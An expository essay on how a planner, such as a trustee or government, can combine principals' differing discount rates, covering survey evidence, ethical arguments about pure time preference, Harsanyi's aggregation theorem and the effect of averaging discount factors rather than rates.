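# Serving several people who discount the future at different rates

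## Discount rates and the problem of acting for several people at once

People tend to care less about a benefit the later it comes, and they differ in how much less. Economists express this attitude as a discount rate, a percentage per year, and their simplest models assume one decision maker with one rate. But in many decisions, a single agent has to choose for several people. Examples include a government that builds a sea wall, a trustee, a couple with a joint account, and an artificial agent with several users. If those people discount the future at different rates, the agent needs a way to combine their attitudes before it can rank its possible plans. Economists and moral philosophers have proposed several ways to do this and still disagree about which to use.

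For example, a trustee looks after a wood that a sister and brother own together. He can open it to them this summer, which would give each of them 10 units of enjoyment, or keep it shut for ten years while young trees grow, which would then give each of them 20. The siblings agree on all of this, but the sister values a benefit 1 percent less for each year it is delayed, and her brother values it 7 percent less. Today, the later opening is worth about 18.1 units to her, so she would wait. It is worth about 9.7 to her brother, so he would slightly prefer the 10 units this summer. The trustee can't follow both plans for the same wood, so either choice goes against one sibling's preference.

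An agent's principals are the people it acts for, and the planner is the agent that chooses for all of them. Here the siblings are the principals and the trustee is the planner.

### Utility, discount factors and discount rates

The units of enjoyment in the example are units of utility, a number that stands for how good an outcome is for a person. A discount factor is the number between 0 and 1 by which a person multiplies utility for each period of delay. A higher factor means more patience. The sister's factor is 0.99 a year and her brother's is 0.93. The discount rate describes the same discounting as the percentage by which the weight on utility falls with each period of delay, which is 1 percent for the sister and 7 percent for her brother.

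Someone who applies the same factor in every period discounts exponentially. Pakhnin (2021), in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, a survey of research on this problem, gives each person a total utility of this form:

U = u(c₀) + d·u(c₁) + d²·u(c₂) + d³·u(c₃) + …

Here c₀ is the person's consumption now, c₁ is their consumption next year, and so on. The function u turns consumption into utility, and d is the discount factor. A benefit t years away gets the weight dᵗ.

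Because of this compounding, small differences in rates matter a great deal over long periods. After 10 years the sister gives a benefit 90 percent of its full weight and her brother gives it 48 percent, so her weight is roughly double his. After 100 years she gives it 37 percent and he gives it 0.07 percent, a ratio of about 500 to 1.

Finance uses a slightly different convention, dividing by 1.07 each year where the brother multiplies by 0.93. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, calculates that $1 million due in 100 years is worth $1,152.45 today at 7 percent using the finance convention. Multiplying by 0.93 gives about $705. The conventions nearly agree at low rates, but the difference grows as rates rise, and some of the survey figures below are very high.

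Exponential discounting is a convenient assumption, but many people do not behave that way. They show present bias: they discount the step from now to the next period more steeply than the same step later on. Suppose a woman cuts the weight on utility by 30 percent for the first year of delay and by 5 percent for each further year. Offered 10 units of utility now or 13 next year, she takes the 10, because the 13 are worth only 9.1 to her. Offered 10 units in five years or 13 in six, she chooses the 13, because the extra year reduces their value by only 5 percent. Five years later, if she may choose again, she takes the 10. An exponential discounter would never switch, because a year's delay always reduces value by the same fraction. *How time preferences differ* (Wang, Rieger and Hens, 2016) reports steeper discounting of the near future in all 53 countries surveyed.

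### Why a rate on money is not a measure of impatience

Most discount rates that people meet in practice apply to money or the goods it buys. Someone can prefer $100 today to $100 in ten years without being impatient. She might die first, the payer might default, or prices might rise. She could also invest the money in the meantime, and she may expect to be richer by then, so that $100 will make less difference to her. Pure time preference, by contrast, means caring less about a utility only because it comes later. Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, define it as the rate at which the value of a little extra consumption falls over time while the amount consumed stays the same.

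The standard way of separating impatience from growing wealth is the Ramsey rule, after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published a theory of optimal saving in 1928:

rate on consumption = pure time preference + (growth rate of consumption × how fast extra consumption loses value)

The last term reflects the fact that an extra dollar matters less as people get richer, just as a meal matters less to a full person than to a hungry one. Economists measure this decline by the percentage that the value of an extra dollar falls when consumption rises by 1 percent. If that figure is 1.5 percent and consumption grows by 2 percent a year, the value of an extra dollar falls by about 3 percent a year from growing wealth alone. Adding a pure time preference of 1 percent gives a discount rate of 4 percent on consumption.

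Now compare her with a man who has no pure time preference whatever, but for whom an extra dollar loses value faster, at 2 percent for each 1 percent of growth. His rate is 0 + 2 × 2, which is also 4 percent. A planner who saw only how these two choose between sums of money would think their attitudes identical. If growth stopped, she would go on discounting at 1 percent and he would not discount at all. So the planner has to know why its principals discount as well as how much, particularly for plans that run into a future that may be poorer than expected. (The simple rule leaves risk out, which can change the rate again.)

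### What principals share and what they can divide

The planner's problem also depends on whether the principals share the outcomes or receive them separately. The wood, like a climate or a public park, is a common stream, a sequence of outcomes that all the principals share. If the wood also earns money from timber, that income is a private stream, because the trustee can divide it and give each sibling a separate sequence of payments. Pakhnin treats the two cases separately, and they differ greatly.

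The trustee can pay the brother more of the timber money in the early years and the sister more in the later ones, which both may prefer to equal halves every year. In Gollier and Zeckhauser's model, a group has a cake to share at each moment, and an efficient division gives the more impatient members larger slices early on and smaller ones later. The trustee can't divide the wood's opening date this way. Many real projects combine shared and divisible benefits. A dam, for example, protects a whole valley from floods and also produces electricity that each household uses and pays for separately.

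### How much people differ

As far as anyone can measure, people's discount rates differ enough for this problem to matter in practice.

The broadest evidence comes from the Global Preference Survey, which was run as part of the 2012 Gallup World Poll and reported in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018). It covers about 80,000 people in 76 countries with about 90 percent of the world's population. Interviewers asked each person to choose between a payment today and a larger payment in 12 months, assuming no inflation. They asked five times, raising or lowering the later sum based on the previous answer, to approach the point where the person had no preference between the two. The sums were hypothetical, in local currency, and scaled to local household incomes. Interviewers also asked how willing people were to give up something today to benefit more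 in the future. The researchers chose these questions because, in an earlier study, people's answers to them had predicted their choices in experiments with real stakes.

The ten most patient countries were all Western European or English-speaking, and 83 percent of all pairs of countries differed in average patience by more than chance was likely to explain. But differences between countries accounted for only 13.5 percent of the variation in patience among individuals, and the rest lay within countries. Some of the variation within countries is surely noise, because misunderstood questions add to the spread of individual answers but mostly cancel out in a national average. Still, noise would have to make up nearly three quarters of all the variation before country differences explained even half of the remainder. A national government therefore faces most of the disagreement that a world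 government would face.

The survey reports patience as a standardised score, which compares people with one another but does not give a yearly rate. Pakhnin reports yearly rates from a study by Wang and colleagues, who questioned, by his count, about 7,000 students. The median across countries is 100 percent, and the rates range from 14 percent in Australia to 1,567 percent in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Under the financial convention used for these figures, a rate of 100 percent means that a student wants twice as much money for waiting a year, and 1,567 percent means nearly 17 times as much. It is hard to believe that either number is pure time preference, because people who cared that little about next year would be unlikely to spend several years at university.

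Estimates of people's discount rates vary widely even when they come from real decisions about large sums. When the United States shrank its armed forces in the early 1990s, it offered departing personnel either an annuity or a lump sum, and Pleeter and Warner (2001), in *The Personal Discount Rate*, studied the choices of more than 65,000 of them. The lump sum equalled six years of annuity payments, according to Horowitz, Tate and Warner (2017), in *Discount Rate Analysis for Blended Retirement System Lump Sum Payments*, while the annuity ran for twice as many years as the person had served. Someone with ten years of service who took the lump sum gave up twenty years of payments for six years' worth. The lump sum made sense only for people with a discount rate above 17 percent, yet most of the departing personnel took it. Pleeter and Warner's estimates range from 0 to over 30 percent a year,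 depending on age, education and other traits, but Gollier and Zeckhauser cite the range as 0 to 70 percent.

A later choice gave much lower estimates. Between 2001 and 2007 the military let people in their fifteenth year of service choose between $30,000 in cash and a more generous pension. Simon, Warner and Pleeter (2015) used these decisions in *Discounting, Cognition, and Financial Awareness* to estimate rates of about 7 percent for enlisted personnel and 2 to 4.3 percent for officers. Horowitz and colleagues, who include one of the researchers behind both studies, think that the circumstances explain much of the gap. The first group, the leavers of the 1990s, had to choose suddenly, in a recession, while losing their jobs, and many may have needed the cash. The second group kept their jobs and had time to plan. Horowitz and colleagues add that a third of the enlisted personnel in the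 later data were contributing to a federal savings plan without a government match. The plan had earned between 3 and 5 percent a year after inflation, so even 7 percent may be too high for those savers. The second group may also have been more patient than the first, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

### What the measurements can and cannot show

The military studies illustrate a general weakness of asking people to choose between money now and money later, which is that their answers depend on everything that makes money now useful. People who cannot borrow and have rent due will take today's payment however much they care about next year. People who can borrow freely at 5 percent have reason to wait for any offer that pays more than that, and if they do, their answers reflect the interest rate rather than their time preference. People who doubt that the later payment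 will arrive look impatient when they are only distrustful. People also don't have to spend a payment on the day it arrives, so its date is a poor guide to when they will enjoy it. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, reviewed three decades of such research, found "spectacular variation" in the rates, and insisted on separating time preference from the other reasons for discounting.

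Some evidence suggests that the surveys do measure something real. Rieger, Wang and Hens (2021), in *Universal time preference*, compared measures built in quite different ways and found that they correlate to a large degree and share a common factor, which helps to predict countries' credit ratings. But across 60 countries, Falk and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.09) between their patience scores and an older survey question on whether children should learn thrift. The most recent review, *The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences* (Becker, Borner and colleagues, 2026), reports broadly similar patterns across the existing data sets, with some systematic differences depending on how researchers measured preferences. A summary of that work, *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, notes that the combined data cover 116 countries, that country rankings are stable across representative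 samples, and that people with higher incomes tend to be more patient.

That last finding has two possible explanations, and stable rankings do not help to choose between them. Patient people may save, study and end up richer, or poor people may have more urgent uses for money today. A planner would want to know which, because a principal who asks for early payment out of need may care about her own future as much as anyone does. The evidence supports the claim that people differ, probably by a lot, but it is a much weaker source for the exact rates of pure time preference that a planner would have to put into a formula. It also leaves open whether impatience deserves any weight.

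Governments sometimes have to choose a single rate anyway. A law for the 2016 fiscal year let American military retirees exchange part of their pension for a lump sum, and it required the Secretary of Defense to calculate the sum from the "average personal discount rates" of military personnel. Horowitz and colleagues reported two averages, 12.2 percent from the 1990s and 5.7 percent from the later choice. They also noted that officers tend to have lower rates than enlisted personnel, and women lower rates than men (Falk and colleagues, by contrast, found women less patient than men). The department's working group refused to let the rate vary with personal characteristics. The department added roughly 4 percentage points to an average of corporate bond yields and used the resulting 6.99 percent for everyone. Horowitz and colleagues expected between 15 and 40 percent of retirees to take the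 lump sum at that rate. Retirees who find the rate too high can keep their full pension, but the siblings who own the wood must both accept the opening date the trustee chooses.

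## Whether a principal's impatience should count

Before the trustee of the wood looks for a compromise between the sister's 1 percent discount rate and her brother's 7 percent, he needs to know whether he should give those rates any weight. If the brother's impatience is simply a mistake, the trustee may serve him better by ignoring it. The answer depends largely on what attitude lies behind the 7 percent. Economists and philosophers use "time preference" for three different attitudes, and a planner has different reasons to respect each.

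### Three attitudes with one name

The most familiar kind of impatience concerns one's own life. A man has it if he spends a bonus on a holiday now although he expects that the same money would bring him more enjoyment later. Both siblings have it, since they discount their own future visits to the wood. Caring less about people who live later is a different attitude. Someone who would rather prevent ten deaths this year than eleven in a century, and is equally sure of success either way, has this attitude even if she saves carefully for her own old age. People also judge what discount rate a society ought to use. An economist can recommend a rate of zero for public projects even if he runs up credit card debt himself.

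Surveys suggest that people's attitudes to the future differ between private and public decisions. *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (Lloyd 2021) cites a survey by Jacobs and Matthews in which people who discounted more in questions about their own lives tended to discount less in questions about public policy. Bechtel and colleagues found no correlation between private time preference and support for four policies with long-term benefits. The Global Preference Survey and the American military studies recorded people's choices about their own money, so they are poor evidence of how much those people care about their great-grandchildren, or of the discount rate they would think right for a climate policy.

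### The case for taking preferences as given

Economists call the idea behind this case consumer sovereignty. People are the authorities on what is good for them, so a planner should let their preferences decide. Robinson, in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis*, finds the core of it in the claim that only the distribution of consumption over time ultimately matters, and that investment projects are just means to it. The argument for counting every principal's discount rate has four premises and a conclusion:

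1. A planner acts for its principals, so it should rank plans by what they care about.
2. How much a person cares about later benefits is part of what she cares about.
3. Nobody else can show that her attitude is incorrect.
4. No principal's attitude ranks above another's.
5. So every principal's discount rate should influence the plan.

The economist Stephen Marglin held in 1963 that a democratic government's only principals are its present citizens, and that it should reflect only their preferences. Future people then matter as much as living people care about them. That may be a lot, since Arrow (1995) notes in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* that Marglin's citizens could care about their own descendants and about other people's.

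Heal and Millner argue in *Discounting under Disagreement* (2013) that nobody can call a person's discount rate incorrect. They treat the rate as an "ethical primitive", a fundamental judgement about how to value distant welfare, and compare disputing it to telling someone they are wrong to prefer whisky to wine. They cite Martin Feldstein (1964) for the conclusion that no rate is privileged and that each should play a role.

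*Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019), a Marginal Revolution blog post, makes a serious argument for counting impatience within a life. It grants that such impatience may be irrational but adds that caring about a basketball team is no easier to defend. A planner who counted only the attitudes people could justify would count very few.

Comparing a discount rate to a taste for whisky is less convincing when the rate affects other people's lives, because the person who prefers whisky is the one who drinks it. Heal and Millner themselves say that people may choose a rate partly by considering fairness between generations and how much saving the rate implies, but nobody chooses whisky that way. A woman who lowers her rate after learning what it would do to her grandchildren is correcting a mistaken judgement rather than changing a taste.

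Suppose a woman of 35 has savings with a trustee and wants to spend most of them before she is 50. She discounts her own utility by 5 percent a year, so enjoyment at 65 counts 21 percent as much to her as the same enjoyment today. The trustee may warn her, and he should make sure she understands the figures. But he has good reasons to let her decide. She will live with the result, she knows her own life better than he does, and overruling her would be treating her like a child.

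Suppose a town votes on the design of a toxic waste store. A cheap design would give the residents 1,000 more units of utility in total, but it will leak in 150 years and reduce the utility of the people living there then by 100,000 units. Every voter discounts at 5 percent, so they count the leak as a loss of about 46 units and unanimously approve the cheap design. None of the reasons for deferring to the saver applies here. The voters will not be alive for the leak, they have no special knowledge of the people who will, and a planner who overruled them would not be meddling in how they run their own lives. Their unanimity isn't reassuring either, because the people with the most reason to object have not been born.

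A follower of Marglin could reply that someone has to decide, and only living people can. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a similar reply, which he called the Argument from Democracy. In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), he and the economist Tyler Cowen answered that this argument concerns whether a government may override a majority, not whether the majority is right to care so little about the future. Arrow also denies that such decisions could result from a social contract, since the present generation makes them alone.

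Even the saver's authority has limits, and they come from the best argument in her favour. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, describes the argument roughly as follows: a person may care less about her distant future because less of her will be around to have it, since her memories, aims and friendships will have changed. But if she will be partly someone else at 65, then at 35 she is partly deciding for someone else, so the argument that supports her impatience also weakens her right to act on it. Ahmed raises a different objection. He argues that the standard version, which counts both direct psychological links, such as memories, and chains of overlapping links, can only support a kind of discounting that leaves a person open to exploitation. This usually means that someone could lead her through a series of trades that are each attractive when offered but together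 make her worse off.

### The case for ignoring the date

Several British writers thought pure time preference was an error. The moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that a person's later good matters as much as her earlier good, apart from uncertainty. The economist Arthur Pigou wrote that "our telescopic faculty is defective", and Frank Ramsey blamed a weak imagination. Lloyd cites some supporting experiments, in which people often imagined a future pleasure or pain as less intense than the same event now. If this is why the saver discounts at 5 percent, her rate is partly a bad estimate of how much she will enjoy things at 65, and a trustee who copies it gives her less of what she wants.

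The philosopher Meghan Sullivan, in *Time Biases* (2018), argues against such preferences without assuming that they come from a failure of imagination. She argues that a date is an arbitrary reason for preferring one good to another, and that a person who acts on it makes her life as a whole go worse. The brother who insists on 10 units this summer gives up 20 units in ten years, and his only reason is that the 10 come sooner. He could answer that he never set out to maximise the total over his life, and so reject the standard Sullivan applies to him. Her argument gives him a good reason to reconsider, but it is less clear that it allows the trustee to decide for him.

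When the effects fall on other people, the argument does not depend on a theory of prudence. Equal gains in well-being matter equally unless the people who receive them differ in some morally relevant way. As the philosopher Simon Caney has argued, living later does not make anyone less needy or less deserving. In Parfit's words, "A mere difference in timing is in itself morally neutral." So a planner should give equal utilities equal weight regardless of when they occur.

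He allows that remoteness in time roughly corresponds with things that do matter, but a planner can count those things directly. If later people will be richer, the Ramsey rule already has a term for it. If humanity might die out, the planner can include the probability, as Nicholas Stern did in his review of the economics of climate change. Stern used a rate of 0.1 percent a year for the risk of extinction and did not discount for time itself, whereas the economist William Nordhaus used a pure rate of 1.5 percent. After 150 years, a harm keeps 86 percent of its weight at Stern's rate and 10 percent at Nordhaus's. John Broome's essay *Discounting the Future* (1994) resolves part of the disagreement by noting that economists usually discount goods, while philosophers object to discounting well-being, so both can be right.

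Nordhaus thought that Stern's position came from British utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise total well-being. In *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, Mogensen points out that John Rawls, perhaps the best-known critic of utilitarianism, also found no grounds for discounting well-being by date.

Governments can try to avoid the dispute by taking a discount rate from the market. In *Choosing the Future*, Millner and Heal (2021) say the two dominant approaches to choosing a social rate rely on market prices and ethics. According to Arrow, the United States set its official rate at 10 percent in 1972 and 7 percent in 1992, after studies of what corporate investments earned, while short-term government bills had returned about 1 percent a year after inflation between 1889 and 1978. A high return elsewhere can be a good reason to turn down a public project that earns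 less. But that reason depends on what else the money could produce, so it would hold even if every principal were perfectly patient.

### How much the present would have to save

Arrow finds equal treatment of all generations reasonable in itself but rejects it because of the sacrifices it would require. He adapts an argument from the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who imagined a world that never ends. Suppose that capital yields a steady return, people can consume the proceeds or reinvest them, and the value of an extra dollar falls by θ percent when consumption rises by 1 percent. Ramsey showed that a planner with no pure time preference should then save 1/θ of all income. Arrow cites estimates of 1.5 or less for θ, which imply saving at least two thirds. He calls this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation" and concludes that pure time preference must be positive,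 which he very tentatively puts at about 1 percent a year.

But in this model a rate of 1 percent hardly helps. If the planner discounts utility at a rate ρ and capital returns α, the best share of income to save is

(1/θ) × (1 − ρ/α).

With θ at 1.5 and a return of 5 percent, a pure rate of 1 percent reduces saving from 67 percent of income to 53 percent. To reduce it to 25 percent, the planner would need a pure rate of about 3.1 percent, which would give a harm in 150 years less than 1 percent of the weight of the same harm today. The model also leaves out technical progress, which would make later people richer even if no one saved for them.

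Cowen and Parfit had a different answer to the worry about excessive sacrifice. They said a planner can limit what any generation has to give up. Discounting at 5 percent would justify both refusing to save two thirds of present income and building the unsafe waste store. The limit would justify only the refusal to save, because a safe design would cost the town only 1,000 units.

Arrow's view is fairly close to this. He argues that moral obligation is agent-relative, so what a person ought to do depends partly on who she is and on her relationship to the people affected. Each generation may give extra weight to its own utility, but it should treat very distant generations alike. He cites a survey in which people gave only slightly more weight to benefits in 100 years than to benefits in 200. Since every generation favours itself in turn, their saving might look much like that of a planner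 with a constant discount rate. Arrow takes this as a foundation for positive pure time preference, although no generation in his account believes in a constant rate. The rate describes the combined result of their separate choices, and that is a weak reason for a planner to adopt it if she could do better.

### Partiality towards nearer generations

Stern set pure time preference aside, but he thought there was "some traction" in the ethical argument that people may favour those close to them. Mogensen develops this argument into what he calls discounting for kinship. A mother can care more about her own child than about a stranger's without thinking that the stranger's child has a lower moral status. Similarly, people alive now might care more about their children than about more distant descendants. Caney is right that living later makes nobody less deserving, and discounting for kinship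 is consistent with that.

Suppose a mother gives a stranger's utility a weight of 1 and her child's a weight of 10, and that the extra 9 halves with each generation. Her grandchild gets 5.5, her great-grandchild 3.25, and a descendant in the fifth generation, about 150 years from now, roughly 1.6. The implied discount rate is about 2 percent a year between her child and grandchild, then falls towards zero because the weight can never drop below 1. Since kinship is a reason to care more about descendants, it would be odd to use it to justify giving them less weight than strangers.

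Parfit had objected for this reason that kinship could not justify the usual constant rate, and Mogensen agrees. He calculates that a constant rate of 1.5 percent over 500 years would be appropriate only for people who valued one of themselves above 1,710 living strangers. He would let the rate fall over time. A society's later plans may then conflict with its earlier ones, but he accepts this because different people with different loyalties make up the society at each date.

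Kinship does little for the voters and their waste store. If they value their own utility ten times as highly as a stranger's, the cheap design saves them the equivalent of 10,000 units, while the leak still counts as at least 100,000. They would have to value themselves more than a hundred times as highly as a stranger to approve it. Parfit also thought that special relationships make no difference to the wrongness of inflicting grave harm. Mogensen replies that it would be much worse to divert a runaway trolley onto one's own child than onto a stranger. That seems right, but it shows that kinship strengthens the duty not to harm one's child. The voters need it to weaken the duty not to harm strangers. (He adds that large policies change who is born, so that later people may not be worse off than they would otherwise have been, though he does not conclude that their suffering is unimportant.)

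Kinship also doesn't justify a single rate. A French voter may discount her own descendants, but most people in Bangladesh are strangers to her whether they live now or in 2150, so she has no kinship reason to prefer the earlier ones. Mogensen answers that people can have reasons together that none of them has alone. Suppose two mothers can save two of three drowning people, but only by acting together. The three are the first mother's son, the second mother's daughter, and a stranger to both women. Neither mother has any reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, yet together they have most reason to save the son and the daughter. Likewise, all living people together may have more reason to care about the next generation than about later ones. This argument could suit a planner who acts for the whole world on climate change, but a national government acts for only some of the parents.

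Lloyd goes further and defends giving weight to nearness in time itself. In his main example, a woman trapped in a bunker can disarm only one of two missiles, one that will kill 5,000 people in five days and one that will kill 6,000 in seventy years. Many of the people he asked thought she should disarm the first. He suggests that people who live close together in time share a moral burden, because they can still influence nearly all the same events, and that this might create special duties, as friendship does. He too sets a minimum on the weight given to later lives, since otherwise saving one person today could outweigh saving a billion in the far future.

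The bunker is modest evidence, because a discount rate of about 0.26 percent a year is enough to favour the 5,000, and some people may privately doubt that a missile will still work in seventy years. The survey evidence that Lloyd discusses, from a 2003 study by Shane Frederick, is mixed. When Frederick asked people to compare a death from pollution next year with one in 100 years, 64 percent called them equally bad. But 54 percent preferred a programme that saved 100 lives now and 50 in 25 years to one that saved 55 now and 105 later. Lloyd sees no contradiction, because people can think two deaths equally bad and still feel a stronger duty to prevent the nearer one. Frederick worried that the questions suggested later lives should count for less. Shared influence over events is also a weak bond compared with friendship, and Lloyd accepts that it gives nobody a reason to favour nearer animals,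 or any others who cannot have duties.

### Filtering preferences before counting them

A planner can take a middle course between accepting every preference as it stands and ignoring impatience altogether. In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi proposed that a planner count the preferences a person would have if she knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. He also excluded hostile preferences such as sadism and envy. In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), Robert Goodin defended this kind of screening in collective decisions.

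Screening works best for impatience within a life. The trustee could show the saver what an ordinary month at 65 would be like on her current plan, and ask again after a few weeks. If her discount rate drops from 5 percent to 2 percent, he has corrected an error by her own standards and should use the lower rate. If a person shows present bias, the trustee can also appeal to her own preferences, because she prefers to wait whenever the choice is far enough in the future.

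Giving voters better information and excluding malicious preferences helps less with the waste store. The voters may know exactly what a leak does and wish nobody any harm, in which case neither step would change their vote. The planner could ignore all preferences about other people's lives, but that would also exclude a parent's concern for her children.

There is also a danger that the planner will use the filter to impose his own view. If he already believes that all pure time preference is irrational, he can declare that a fully rational person would have none and set every principal's rate of it to zero. A filter respects the saver's authority when she could recognise the correction as an improvement, which is why it matters that the trustee asks her again.

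### Tastes and judgements

Economists also differ in the pure rates of time preference they recommend for public projects. *Resolving Intertemporal Conflicts* (Millner and Heal, 2014) presents a survey with 180 responses from economists who had published on discounting, and their recommended rates vary widely. A planner might treat these answers as estimates of a single correct rate, or as preferences that can differ without anyone being mistaken.

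Differing judgements can be evidence about a right answer, while differing tastes call for a compromise. If ten thermometers give different readings, there is still one temperature, so the planner gives the more reliable instruments more weight, discards the broken one, and counts ten readings copied from a single instrument as one. If ten diners want different dishes, there is no correct dish for the group to discover. Each diner's wish counts because he has to eat the meal, and ten people who want fish count as ten even if they all learned to like it from the same cook.

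The economist Martin Weitzman took the first approach in 2001. He collected opinions about the right discount rate on consumption, treated them as uncertain estimates of a true rate, and averaged the discount factors they implied. Millner and Heal report Freeman and Groom's objection that such opinions mix ethical views with forecasts of economic growth. The forecasts are estimates, but the ethical views are estimates only if there is a moral fact for them to be right or wrong about, which philosophers dispute. Still, people who argue about the rate give reasons and sometimes change their minds, which they seldom do about their tastes in food.

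If there is one correct rate for some attitude, and the planner may correct his principals' attitudes to match it, he doesn't need to aggregate their different rates for that attitude. For example, if the date alone should never reduce concern for other people, and the planner may act on this, he uses a rate of zero for both a voter who discounts the victims of a leak at 1 percent and a neighbour who discounts them at 7 percent, just as he would correct two different mistakes in arithmetic. If he is unsure what the correct rate is, he needs better evidence, and a compromise between the voters is useful only to the extent that their opinions provide it.

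Both conditions can fail. A government may be correct about the rate and still have no right to overrule its voters. And if it is permissible to favour one's own kin, there may be many correct rates, one for each principal and each set of descendants. Principals could then disagree without any of them being mistaken, and the planner would have to combine their attitudes after all.

The siblings leave the trustee in a similar position. He can explain the figures to the brother, walk him through the young trees and ask him to picture a visit in ten years. If the brother still discounts his own enjoyment at 7 percent, the trustee has no clear authority to substitute another rate. The brother's impatience also affects his sister, but that is a reason to weigh his preference against hers, and the trustee still needs a way to do so.

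## Adding up utilities that are discounted at different rates

The simplest way for the trustee to weigh the siblings' preferences is to add up their utilities. He works out what each plan is worth to each sibling at that sibling's own discount rate, and chooses the plan with the larger total. Opening the wood this summer is worth 10 units to each, or 20 in all. Waiting ten years is worth 18.1 units to the sister and 9.7 to her brother, or 27.8 in all, so the trustee waits. The brother loses about 0.3 units and his sister gains about 8.1. The trustee would open the wood this summer only if he counted the brother's units more than 25 times as heavily as the sister's.

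He could have combined the numbers in other ways. For example, if he judged each plan only by the sibling who gets less from it, he would open the wood now, because 10 is more than 9.7. Planners usually add the utilities, and the main theoretical reason is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem covers choices between gambles as well as choices between certain outcomes. It has three premises:

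1. Each principal ranks gambles by expected utility, which means multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.
2. The planner also ranks gambles by expected utility, using a utility function of its own.
3. If every principal is indifferent between two gambles, the planner is indifferent too.

Harsanyi proved that the planner's utility must then be a weighted sum of the principals' utilities, apart from a constant that never affects a choice:

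W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + w₃U₃ + …

The multipliers w are called Pareto weights, after the Pareto principle, which holds that if every principal prefers one plan to another, the planner should prefer it too. Premise 3 is a version of this principle for cases of indifference. If the planner also prefers a gamble whenever at least one principal prefers it and none prefers the alternative, all the weights are positive.

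A coin toss shows why the premises lead to addition. Suppose plan A gives the sister 10 units and her brother 4, plan B gives her 2 and him 8, and plan C gives each of them 6. If the trustee tosses a coin between A and B, each sibling expects 6 units, so both are indifferent between the toss and plan C. By premise 3, the trustee is indifferent too. By premise 2, he values the toss exactly halfway between A and B, so he must value C there too.

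Multiplying the siblings' utilities fails this test. The product is 40 for A and 16 for B, so C should be worth 28, halfway between them, but its product is 36. Using only the lower utility also fails, because A is then worth 4, B is worth 2 and C is worth 6, when C should be worth 3. A rule must pass for every pair of plans and every probability, and only a weighted sum does.

A trustee who dislikes inequality could reject premise 3. The coin toss is certain to leave one sibling with much less than the other, whereas plan C treats them alike, and he may care about the inequality even if neither sibling does. Someone who accepts all three premises only has to choose the weights, but the theorem provides no basis for choosing them.

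### The group's discount function

On a common stream such as the wood, both siblings get the same enjoyment in each year and differ only in how they discount it. The trustee can therefore collect the terms for each year. If the weights add up to 1, a unit of enjoyment t years from now counts for

D(t) = w₁ × 0.99ᵗ + w₂ × 0.93ᵗ

in his total. This is the group's discount function, and as Pakhnin shows, it is simply the weighted average of the individual ones. With equal weights it gives these figures:

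| Years from now | Weight for the sister | Weight for the brother | Weight for the group | Group's average yearly rate up to then | Group's rate for the following year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 4.0% |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.484 | 0.694 | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| 30 | 0.740 | 0.113 | 0.427 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.0007 | 0.183 | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The group's rate falls even though neither sibling's rate changes. The rate for any given year is an average of 1 percent and 7 percent, weighted by how much each sibling still values benefits that far away. After 30 years the sister's weight is between six and seven times her brother's. After 100 years he gives any benefit so little weight that he hardly cares whether it comes in year 100 or year 101, so the sister's preference determines the group's choice between them.

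The algebra shows where the rate ends up. The discount function can be rewritten as

D(t) = 0.99ᵗ × [w₁ + w₂ × (0.93/0.99)ᵗ]

Since 0.93/0.99 is less than 1, the last term shrinks towards zero, and the group ends up discounting by a factor of 0.99 a year, as the sister does. The same argument works for any number of people. As long as the most patient person has positive weight, the group's rate falls towards that person's rate.

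Small weights only delay this. Suppose 100 people with equal weight share the wood, and 99 discount at 7 percent while one discounts at 1 percent. The group's rate starts at 6.94 percent. It falls to 4 percent after about 74 years, when the patient person has as much weight left as the other 99 together. That is a lot of influence for one person, and it gives anyone who wants a say over the far future a reason to exaggerate their patience. In defence of the sum, the 99 lose very little by their own reckoning, since each gives a benefit 74 years away less than half a percent of its full weight.

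Greater disagreement about discount rates also makes the group more patient, a finding Pakhnin credits to Nocetti and colleagues (2008). If the siblings' rates were 3 and 5 percent instead of 1 and 7 percent, the average would still be 4 percent, but a benefit in 100 years would get a weight of only 0.027 instead of 0.183.

### Averaging rates and averaging discount factors

Discounting every year at the average of the two rates, 4 percent, gives about the same weight as averaging the discount functions over ten years, but a much smaller one over a century. At ten years, the constant rate gives a weight of 0.665 and the averaged function gives 0.694. At a hundred years, the constant rate gives 0.017, about a tenth of what the averaged function gives.

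Averaging discount factors can lead to the opposite decision from averaging discount rates. Suppose that in the town choosing a design for its toxic waste store, half the voters discount at 1 percent and half at 7 percent (leaving aside whether their impatience should count at all when the victims are other people). The cheap design saves 1,000 units now and does 100,000 units of harm in 150 years. Voters at 1 percent count that harm as about 22,100 units, and voters at 7 percent count it as about 2. A planner who averages their discount factors counts it as about 11,100 units and rejects the cheap design. A planner who averages their rates discounts at a constant 4 percent, counts the harm as only 219 units, and approves the design.

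Averaging the rates reflects neither group's view of the harm. It treats every voter as moderately impatient, and at a moderate discount rate, a harm 150 years away counts for almost nothing. Averaging the discount factors for the year of the leak takes into account that half the voters still care about it a good deal. If the planner wants to add up utilities, he has to use the averaged factors, because the sum weights the harm by each voter's discount factor.

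### When the rates are estimates

In a 1998 article, Martin Weitzman found a similar pattern for a planner who does not know the right discount rate on consumption. As Heal and Millner summarise his result, in the long run the planner should use the lowest rate that might be correct.

Suppose a sea wall will save $1 million in 100 years, and the planner thinks that 1 percent and 7 percent are equally likely to be the right discount rate. The saving is worth about $366,000 today at 1 percent and $705 at 7 percent, so its expected value is about $183,000. A constant rate of 4 percent, the average of the two, would give only about $17,000. Almost all of the expected value comes from the 1 percent case, because the saving is nearly worthless today at 7 percent.

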